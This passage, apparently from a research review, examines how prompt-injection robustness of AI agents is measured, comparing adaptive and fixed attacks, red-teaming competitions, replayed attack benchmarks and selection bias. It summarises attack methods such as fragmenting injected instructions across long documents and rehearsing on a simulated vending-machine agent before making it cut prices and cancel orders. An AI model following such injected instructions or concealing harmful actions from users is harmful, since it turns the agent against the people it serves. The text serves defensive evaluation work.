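| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

Against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the others against adaptive attacks, with ASRs of 98% and 100%.

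Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure and chose the attack to suit the defence. Even with better procedures, attack success rates above 95% would separate defences no better than rates of 1% or 2% do. To rank models, testers need results at attack budgets where some attacks succeed and others fail.

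### When adaptation reverses the order

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of adaptation changing a ranking. Their benchmark consists mostly of injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. They sampled 1,024 tasks and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts per task against each of seven models. The first attempt always used the original injection. If it failed, a language model acting as critic identified the reason, and another model revised the injection's wording, formatting or position.

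| Model | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

With the original injections, GPT-5.5 looks about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5. The percentages correspond to 5 successful attacks against GPT-5.5 and 21 against Sonnet 5, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002. Both models faced the same tasks, so McNemar's test is more appropriate. The published totals don't show how many tasks had successful attacks against both models, but McNemar's p-value is 0.0025 if there were none and smaller if there were any.

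The difference is probably real. In a separate test with replayed injections, Chen and colleagues compared what models did when asked to detect an injection with what they did when carrying out the user's task on the same page. Sonnet 5 both flagged the injection and followed it on 19.74% of pages, against 1.97% for GPT-5.5. (These rates are higher partly because any step towards the injected instruction counted as following it.)

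When attackers adapt to each model, the order reverses. Attacks succeeded on 668 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 314 against Sonnet 5, a difference of 34.6 percentage points with a 95% interval of 30.5 to 38.6. On 284 of the 314 tasks where attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, they succeeded against all seven models. Of these two models, therefore, only Sonnet 5 failed on at most 30 tasks, and only GPT-5.5 failed on at least 354.

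These intervals and p-values treat the tasks as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are because many injections use similar tricks. The difference with the original injections would no longer be statistically significant if the design effect exceeded about 2.6, while the difference after adaptation would still be significant with a design effect of 60.

Both results are statistically significant. The first test shows that GPT-5.5 is more resistant to the original injections as written, while the adaptive test shows that Sonnet 5 is more resistant when this attacker can revise them. A buyer worried about adaptive attackers would have chosen the wrong model from the first result, and its p-value of 0.002 would have given them false confidence in that choice. Replaying the original injections on another 100,000 pages would have lowered the p-value further without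 correcting the mistake.

Some of the rise comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. If every task carried the same 0.49% risk, replaying the original injection 64 times would succeed against GPT-5.5 on 27% of tasks, and any variation in risk between tasks would lower that figure. Even at the top of the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's single-attempt rate, about 1.1%, replays would succeed on at most about half the tasks, so the revisions must have contributed to the 65.23%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 73%, so repetition alone could account for its 30.66%. Giving the original injections 64 attempts as well would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of revision.

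The reversal means that the curves for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 cross somewhere between the first attempt and the sixty-fourth. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ASR rose from 4.00% to 78.91% within eight attempts, so the crossing may come early. But an attacker with only one or two attempts might still find GPT-5.5 harder to break than Sonnet 5.

Other features of the test matter less for this comparison. Most attacker goals only required a change in the agent's answer, but Sonnet 5 also did better where the attacker had to change files, messages or other stored data (7.90% against 28.52%). The models that revised the injections came from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the critic was Claude Opus 4.7. If models are better at attacking models from the same developer, Sonnet 5 was at a disadvantage and still came first. But it could also have had an advantage, for example if Anthropic had trained it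 against attacks written by earlier Claude models. Without the two models' completion rates on injection-free pages, it is hard to rule out that Sonnet 5 did better partly because it completed fewer tasks.

Safeguards can also look more effective against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues put their own injection detector in front of Flash-Lite. It cut the success rate of the original injections by two thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%. The reduction was about a quarter after eight adaptive attempts, from 78.91% to 60.35%, and about a tenth after 64, from 93.55% to 84.18%. The detector also lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed on clean pages from 97.85% to 91.21%.

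Adapting attacks to each model doesn't always change how the models rank. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two older benchmarks to compare fixed attacks with attacks revised by a language model.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adapted | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
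| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

On AgentDojo, the four models ranked in the same order under adaptive attacks as under fixed ones. On InjecAgent, DeepSeek and Qwen changed places. They had been practically tied under fixed attacks, at 8 and 9 successes in 248 cases, but differed widely under adaptive ones. AgentVigil, an older adaptive attacker, produced the same ranking as *IterInject* on both benchmarks, which makes the adapted ranking more convincing.

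The smaller increases on AgentDojo are harder to interpret because an 8-billion-parameter model revised the attacks there, while a different model, Seed-1.6, revised them on InjecAgent. The agents may have been harder to break on AgentDojo, or the attacker may have been weaker.

### Attacker strength

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows how much attack success can depend on the attacker. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from the public competition described earlier and compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers, all attacking GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Because the target was the same, the 71-point gap comes from the attackers and their effort. It is twice the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in *BrowseSafe++*. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to skill and how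 much to persistence.

Nasr and colleagues tested automated search and human attackers on a selected set of scenarios and defences. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100% of the time, but more than 500 people took part, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. A report that a model resisted "human red-teaming" or "automated red-teaming" is therefore of little use unless it also describes how capable the attackers were and how hard they tried.

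An automated attacker's success depends on its search method and on the model that writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, TAP, in which a language model writes attacks and refines the promising ones, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.2%. GCG, which uses the target's internal weights to choose words, reached only 24.1% despite having more access to the target. TAP worked better when a more capable model wrote the attacks, but models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. Recording those refusals as failed attacks would overstate the target's resistance, which testers can avoid by counting them separately.

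MetaSecAlign's ASR was about 2% with fixed attacks on AgentDojo, 22% with AutoInject, which uses a small trained model, and 96% with the search by Nasr and colleagues. Attacker skill doesn't explain the whole difference between 22% and 96%, because the tests used different scenarios. Chen and colleagues, who developed AutoInject, also note that the stronger search lets the attacker see the agent's full output, which someone planting an injection in an email usually couldn't see.

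Switching attackers can change the models' ranking as well as their ASRs. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran several adaptive attackers against seven models, using the same 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal each time. Their own attack, AdaLCPI, splits the attacker's instruction into fragments and hides them in a long document. The "Trojan Hippo-style" attack uses the same search but keeps the instruction in one piece.

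| Model | TAP | Trojan Hippo-style | AdaLCPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.6% | 37.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.3% | 46.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84.0% | 54.3% | 61.7% |

Ministral was by far the least resistant model against TAP, but the third most resistant against AdaLCPI. Gemma fell from fourth to last. This may be because AdaLCPI only works if the agent can find the fragments and combine them, which may be harder for weaker models. Even the fairest of the designs above, in which the attacker searches against each model separately, therefore gives a ranking that depends on the attacker.

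Luna is the exception. It ranked first against two of these attackers and second against TAP, behind Qwen by one successful attack. AdaLCPI succeeded against Luna in 7 of 81 cases and against the next most resistant model in 47. That large lead, together with Luna's high rank against such different attackers, is good evidence that it is the most resistant of the seven models, at least in scenarios like these.

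### How much search runs vary

Unusually, Lee and colleagues measured how much results vary between search runs. They ran two of their attacks three times on each of four of the models, using a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) each time. The table gives the mean ASR over the three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Trojan Hippo-style | AdaLCPI |
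|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 8.2% (1.9 points) | 68.3% (3.8 points) |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.0% (5.8 points) | 73.7% (2.6 points) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3% (3.3 points) | 90.5% (1.4 points) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8% (3.8 points) | 65.8% (0.7 points) |

Three runs are enough to show that some of the large differences aren't due to a lucky search. AdaLCPI beat the Trojan Hippo-style attack by at least 23 points on every model. The runs also support a reversal in ranking between two models, with GPT-5.1 easier to attack than Gemma by 9.5 points under the Trojan Hippo-style attack but harder by 24.7 points under AdaLCPI.

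But three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For GPT-5.1's estimate of 0.7 points, the interval is 0.4 to 4.4 points, so its results may be no steadier than Qwen's.

Pooling all eight standard deviations gives a better estimate, about 3.3 points, if the true variation is similar in each case. With that much variation and three runs per model, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten points. GPT-5.1's 2.5-point lead over Qwen against AdaLCPI is much too small to distinguish from chance.

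The standard deviations also understate how much luck affects a single search. Each run's ASR is an average over 81 cases, each with its own search, and averaging cancels out much of the luck. If the searches are independent, a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the average corresponds to about 30 points for a typical case. One failed search in one scenario is therefore very weak evidence that a model resists attacks.

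The same averaging helps *BrowseSafe++*, which reports one search per task. With 1,024 tasks, lucky and unlucky searches should largely cancel out. Averaging works less well when later searches build on earlier ones, as in *IterInject*, which prioritizes disguises that worked on earlier targets. A lucky early search can then affect many later results, and only repeating the whole campaign would show how much.

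The three runs by Lee and colleagues all used the same 81 cases, built from only nine user tasks, so their standard deviations don't include variation between tasks.

### How many tries a real attacker gets

A common objection to these experiments is that real attackers rarely get unlimited tries at the exact system they want to break. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it or why the attack failed. In *BrowseSafe++*, however, the attacker learns which parts of its goal the agent didn't carry out and gets a critic's analysis of each failure. A real company might also notice dozens of failed attacks and block their source. On this view, the ASR after 64 attempts exaggerates the danger, and a ranking based on it may favour the wrong model.

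Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with large resources. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can overcome it with, say, a day of computing on ordinary hardware. They say they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. That difficulty matters a great deal to a buyer choosing between two breakable models.

Attackers can also practise without alerting the victim, because anyone can pay for access to the same commercial model and build an imitation of the target system around it. OpenAI tested this on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated version, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over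 $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

This shows that limiting live attempts doesn't always give much protection, but it is only one case, and the simulation was very close. When the simulation is less accurate, more attacks may fail, as most of the *INFUSE* attacks did in commercial coding tools.

The right number of attempts to allow the attacker depends on the product. An attacker can study a popular browser agent for months and then try the best attack on thousands of users, so results after many attempts are relevant. For an internal tool that outsiders can't copy or observe, the first few attempts matter more.

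For many products, the most realistic test would be to refine attacks on a copy of each model in one harness and then try each attack once in a different harness. The resulting ASRs would probably fall between the two columns for *BrowseSafe++*. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 rank in opposite orders in those columns, so we can't tell from the existing results which would do better.

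## Red-teaming competitions and public challenges

In a competition with prize money, hundreds of people attack the same models. They adapt as they go and try more varied attacks than any one automated attacker. But the organisers don't control who attacks which model, which makes the attack success rates hard to compare.

### From the 2025 competition to the Arena

In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran the largest public competition of this kind up to that time. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prizes totaled $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and about 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Participants could type attacks directly to the agent or plant them in tool results.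 Gray Swan (2025) published attack success rates ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Participants broke every model in every scenario, so counting broken scenarios couldn't separate the models. Five participants each finished with 924 distinct breaks (44 scenarios times 21 models), presumably the highest possible score.

Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran it on 19 models. One attempt broke between 20% and 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models, so attack success was already near its ceiling when the benchmark was released. They planned to keep a private leaderboard and refresh it with attacks from later competitions.

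The next big competition was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, discussed in earlier sections, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts. Anthropic proposed it, Gray Swan hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. Prizes totaled $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a graphical interface. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, so the published rates for each model cover at most 37 scenarios.

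Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 successes spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, or roughly 1,670 successes, with at least one in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Kimi K2 (4.8%) were in between. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons can help people choose between them.

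The Arena has since become a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026 and then opened a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses. (One later round supplied a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which the next section covers.)

### Why the rates are observational

Participants in a competition choose which models to attack, so a model's attack success rate depends partly on who chose to attack it. Comparing hospitals by their death rates has the same problem if the sickest patients prefer one hospital. In an experiment, the testers would instead assign attackers to models, ideally at random.

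Suppose two models are equally robust. Experts succeed in 6% of their attempts against either one and beginners in 1%, but most of the experts happen to attack model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by experts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts by beginners | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Successes | 480 + 20 = 500 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| ASR | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Model A looks two and a half times as easy to attack. The 95% interval for the gap is 2.5 to 3.5 points, so chance doesn't explain it. The gap disappears when experts are compared with experts and beginners with beginners. It also disappears when the two groups are given equal weight, which puts both models at 3.5%. Either correction needs a record of who made each attempt.

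Differences in skill can easily be this large. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) covers another AI hacking contest with 217 active players, of whom about 98% solved the first challenge and about 34% solved the last. Effort is uneven too. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes.

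Prize rules affect where participants direct that effort. Under the 2025 rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants earned nothing for breaking the same model twice in the same scenario, so they had a reason to move on after a success to combinations of model and scenario they had not yet broken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 118,905 attempts, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382.

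A rule like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose attacks on one model succeed 50% of the time in one scenario and 1% in another, while attacks on a second model succeed 5% of the time in both. With equal numbers of attempts in each scenario, the models' ASRs are 25.5% and 5%. If everyone instead keeps trying each scenario until they succeed and then stops, two successes against the first model take 102 attempts on average, for an ASR of about 2%, while the second model's ASR stays at 5%.

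Nasr and colleagues ran a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. This prize rewards entrants for shortening an attack that already works, which adds successes without finding any new weakness.

Participants choose scenarios as well as models. In 2025, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, so a model whose attackers preferred the indirect scenarios would look worse. (The combined figure is 12.7%, compared with 3.5% of all attempts, so these percentages must leave many attempts out.)

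Participants also reuse successful attacks across scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical successful attacks, all by one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They had removed exact duplicates, but an attack that differed by one character still counted as new. Whether that participant tried a particular model could noticeably affect its ASR, at least for models with few successes. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the number of successes rose sharply at about the time participants discovered such templates.

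Models that join late face attackers who have already practised. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 competition near the end and received only 13,958 attempts, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate of 2.50%. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena at the start of the second main wave, so it faced different scenarios from the other models as well as better-prepared attackers.

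### Anonymous names, equal pay and replayed attacks

The Arena's organisers gave each participant a different random set of code names for the models. The list was alphabetical by code name, so the default model was effectively random. This stops people from targeting a company they dislike or avoiding a model with a tough reputation. But anyone can still tell an easy target from a hard one after a few tries, because code names don't hide how a model behaves. Opus 4.5 received 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of nearly 21,000 per model, so participants may well have been giving up on it. Its 0.5% attack success rate overstates its weakness if beginners gave up first, but understates it if experts left for easier prizes.

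Dziemian and colleagues reply that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and that the models with more attackers didn't have higher ASRs. But with 464 participants, a typical person tried only about four of the 13 models, so the groups attacking any two models were largely different people. We also learn little from the number of attackers when 50 people do most of the attacking. Dziemian and colleagues also argue that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model and that the order of the models stayed largely stable. But the same pattern would appear if each model's mix of attackers stayed steady over time, even if the mix differed between models.

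The 2025 competition rewarded breaks equally across models, so there was no extra reward for breaking a famous company's model. However, equal rewards draw people who want quick money to the weakest models. Gray Swan partly offset this with a $300 bounty for the first person to break a given model in all of a wave's scenarios, and with leaderboards that nobody could top without breaking the hard models. The Arena paper gives only the total prize money, so its incentives are harder to judge.

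Replaying attacks gives the most controlled comparison, because attackers no longer choose which model to target. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against the 13 models and two others. Models that can't read images faced 2,449. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an ASR of 2.5%. The highest rates were 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the least resistant by a wide margin in the live competition, had an ASR of 45%, lower than both.

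Replay has its own bias, because the set of attacks depends on which models people had already broken. In this set, 344 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A set made up mostly of attacks on weak models therefore makes strong models look more resistant than they are.

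Each model was also tested on the attacks chosen because they had worked on it, which puts models with many such attacks at a disadvantage. The effect is limited. Even if all 344 attacks chosen for working on Gemini worked again, leaving them out would lower its ASR from 45% to about 37%. At least half of the 44 chosen for working on Opus 4.5 worked again, so its ASR on the remaining attacks was at most about 1.7%.

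Many attacks failed on a second try against the same model, which is a problem for the live results too. The organisers judged each attack only once, so some of the 8,648 successes were luck.

### Which differences hold up

Resampling by participant would be the best check, because it would show whether a ranking depends on a few prolific people. The participant-level data aren't public, but CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could do it because they have the full dataset. The paper's confidence intervals can't replace this check. For scenarios with tools, it reports an attack success rate of 4.82% with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about the interval 90,000 independent attempts would produce, but these attempts came from at most 18 scenarios and mostly from a few dozen people.

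For some pairs of models, the published totals are enough to compare results scenario by scenario. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13, so 24 scenarios were broken only for Gemini and none only for Opus. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about one in eight million, and resampling the scenarios gives a range of 49 to 78 percentage points for the difference in the share of scenarios broken. However, Gemini received about 7,600 more attempts. At the success rate observed against Opus, that many additional attempts would have produced about 40 more successes, and 24 of them would each have had to break a different new scenario to close the gap.

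Differences between the attackers who chose each model are also unlikely to explain the gap. Gemini's ASR was 17 times as high as Opus's, so its attackers would have had to be 17 times as successful per attempt against the same model. In the invented example, experts were six times as successful as beginners, so the gap would be only sixfold even if all the experts attacked one model and all the beginners attacked the other.

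Opus 4.5 also did better than DeepSeek V3.1, which was successfully attacked in all of its scenarios. (The paper gives the number of scenarios as 37 in one place, but also says that DeepSeek was tested only on the 29 without images.) Attacks succeeded against Opus in at most 13 of those 29, so there were at least 16 in which they succeeded only against DeepSeek, which gives a p-value of 0.00003 or less.

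The order within the Claude family is much less certain. If Sonnet 4.5 received as many attempts as Opus 4.5, the difference between their rates of 1.0% and 0.5% stops being significant once the design effect passes about five. With about 80 attempts per participant on each model, a correlation of only 0.05 between one person's attempts would raise the design effect to that level. The difference between Sonnet and Haiku would lose significance with almost any clustering. Haiku also ran with thinking enabled, while the other two models ran without it.

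The scoring rule exaggerates the gaps as well. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 met them in 23.7% of its cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2.1% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku. If only the harmful action counts, Gemini's rate is about eight times that of Opus instead of 17 times, and the three Claude models are nearly level.

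Opus 4.5 ranked first with both live and replayed attacks, but Gemini ranked last only with live ones. Attacks that had broken GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus. The live competition let attackers adapt but also let them choose their targets, while the replay allowed neither. Because the two methods have such different flaws, their agreement on Opus is reassuring.

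### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News and invited people to make the assistant leak a file of secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days, 1,600 senders sent it 4,000 emails, and none succeeded (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). By June, there had been 6,000 attempts in total and the assistant had still not leaked the file (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

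The rule for zero successes given earlier would put the ASR below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But that bound applies only to further emails from the same crowd to the same assistant. It can't be used to estimate a skilled attacker's success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 6,000 emails came from skilled attackers. Suppose 20 of them came from people good enough to succeed one time in ten. There would still be a 12% chance that all 20 failed, so the result is compatible with such people having taken part. Yet one such person would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 independent tries. If no skilled attacker took part, the 6,000 failures are almost no evidence of what one could do. Someone with a valuable technique might also have kept it out of a public challenge whose organiser was logging every email.

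The emails weren't independent tests either. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant started skipping messages that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious message among a week of ordinary ones gets no such warning. Most senders also tried only once, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

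Other tests of the same model also suggest that the supposed upper bound is too low. In *LivePI*, one of the 50 email attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, a rate 40 times that bound, although the harness and attacker goals were different.

The challenge is still mildly encouraging about resistance to casual attackers. Willison takes it as a sign that developers' training against injections is working, but he would not deploy an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The challenge does not show whether Opus 4.6 is safer than its rivals, since no other model received the emails. Irrarázaval says he would like to test weaker models too. If the same senders had broken one of those, their failure against Opus 4.6 would be considerably stronger evidence of its resistance.

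## How attack sets are selected, duplicated and leaked into training

A competition produces thousands of successful attacks, and organisers turn some of them into a benchmark that testers can replay against newer models. The choice of which attacks to keep can favour one model over another. The same attacks may later end up in the training data of the models being tested.

### How the Gray Swan benchmark got its 1,130 attacks

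Anthropic compares its models with those of other companies on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark, which dates from early 2026. Anthropic describes roughly this process:

1. Participants in a competition attacked a group of leading models in 28 new scenarios, which covered coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.
2. After removing duplicates, Anthropic kept 1,130 attacks that "showed high transferability across target models", or about 40 per scenario.
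3. Testers replay those attacks against each new model.

Anthropic doesn't say how it identified duplicates, how widely an attack had to transfer, or how many attacks it dropped.

The system card warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is "not directly comparable" with the others, because participants had attacked that model in the competition. They could watch how the model responded and revise their text until it worked, so the collection contains attacks fitted to its weaknesses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the same warning about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and adds that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not in the competition. Neither card lists all the models that participants attacked.

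An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Models A and B are equally robust. Out of 1,000 attacks, 40 exploit a weakness found only in A, 40 exploit one found only in B, 20 exploit one found in both, and 900 never work. An attack succeeds half the time against a model with the weakness it exploits, so both models have an attack success rate of 3%. The testers try every attack once on A, keep the ones that succeed, and replay those on both models.

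| Weakness | Attacks | Kept | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has it | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Only B has it | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both have it | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither has it | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 5 (17%) |

Model A now looks three times as easy to attack as model B. If the testers had collected attacks on B instead, the ranking would be reversed.

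Keeping only attacks that transfer reduces this bias. If an attack must succeed on both A and B to be kept, every remaining attack exploits the shared weakness, and both models score 50% on replay. But the filter also discards every attack on a weakness that only one model has. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attacks, instead of 40, exploited weaknesses that only B has. B's ASR would be 11%, nearly four times A's, but the two models would still tie on the filtered benchmark.

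The attacks that pass such a filter may also be an unusual minority. *APort Vault* (*APort Vault* (2026) is a benchmark of agents that authorise payments) replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Only 83 of them beat any model, 43 of those beat exactly one, and 12 beat three or more. (These counts leave out a level in which the agent's own prompt told it to comply.)

For the IPI benchmark, outsiders can't tell whether selection helps or hurts Claude overall. Later Claude models may share weaknesses with Sonnet 4.6, which would make them look worse. But any attacks in the set that were collected against weak models would make strong ones look better, as in the replay after the first Arena competition. Anthropic may also have trained on the attacks that beat Sonnet 4.6. After that competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the successful attacks on their own models, but neither system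 card describes what happened after this round. GPT-5.5's result is less affected by selection than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but if an older GPT model was among the targets, GPT-5.5 could have inherited some of its weaknesses.

Selection can also make a model look more resistant than it is. The public sample from the first Arena competition consists of 95 attacks that succeeded against a Qwen model and failed against every closed model in the competition. If one of those closed models resists all 95, it only repeats the result the organisers used to select them. *CT0* (2026), which used the sample to test a small security model, notes that the sample isn't representative.

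### How many different attacks there are

In the first Arena competition, the organisers removed only exact copies, and only within the same model and scenario, so a text that succeeded against five models could enter the benchmark five times. If the 2026 round used the same method, near-copies probably remain among the 1,130 attacks. The transferability filter may have raised the share of near-copies, because participants have the most reason to reuse templates that work across models.

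Dziemian and colleagues later searched for near-copies by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and linking attacks with similar lists. Besides the group of 63 already mentioned, they found four smaller groups that each spanned at least three scenarios, for a total of 117 attacks. Three of those four groups also each came from a single participant.

Ideas are harder to count than texts because the count depends on how finely one divides them. In the same study, a language model labeled the strategies in every submission, producing more than 150,000 labels. Clustering reduced these to nearly 1,000 strategies, and further merging left 27.

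*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) counts 208,095 unique attacks in LLMail-Inject, all from a competition against an email assistant. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes another contest, in which many of the 1,433 winning attacks shared rhetorical patterns that worked across unrelated applications.

A simple calculation shows what repetition costs. Suppose that attacks using the same trick either all work on a model or all fail, and that a share wᵢ of the benchmark uses trick i. The benchmark then carries as much information as

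$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

attacks with a different trick each. Take a benchmark of 1,000 attacks in which 500 use one trick and the rest use 50 other tricks, ten attacks each. The sum is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so the 1,000 attacks are worth about four. A model that resists only the commonest trick would have an ASR of 50%, and so would one that resists the other 50 tricks but not that one.

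If 1,000 attacks use only four tricks, they would be equivalent to somewhere between four and 1,000 independent attacks, because real attacks that share a trick don't all succeed or fail together. Testers could narrow that range by publishing results for each group of similar attacks. They could also average the results within each trick and then across tricks, so that a popular trick counts only once.

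### When the larger collection gave the weaker defence

Repetition also affects what a model learns from attacks. In an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two attack collections produced agents that were easier to hijack, as Zorz (2026) reported in the Help Net Security article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

He et al. ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 cases from AgentDyn. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attack methods that neither copy had seen. They did the same with a Llama model, and tried two training methods for each model. The table shows how many of the 40 cases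 the most successful of the three attacks broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of four settings, but three of the four differences are only one or two cases. The fourth is 19 against 11, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.1. The two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so only the Qwen results compare a much larger collection with a smaller one. The larger collection gave the better defence in one of those two results and the worse defence in the other. The experiment shows that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't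 guarantee a better defence, but it is only weak evidence that a larger collection makes the defence worse.

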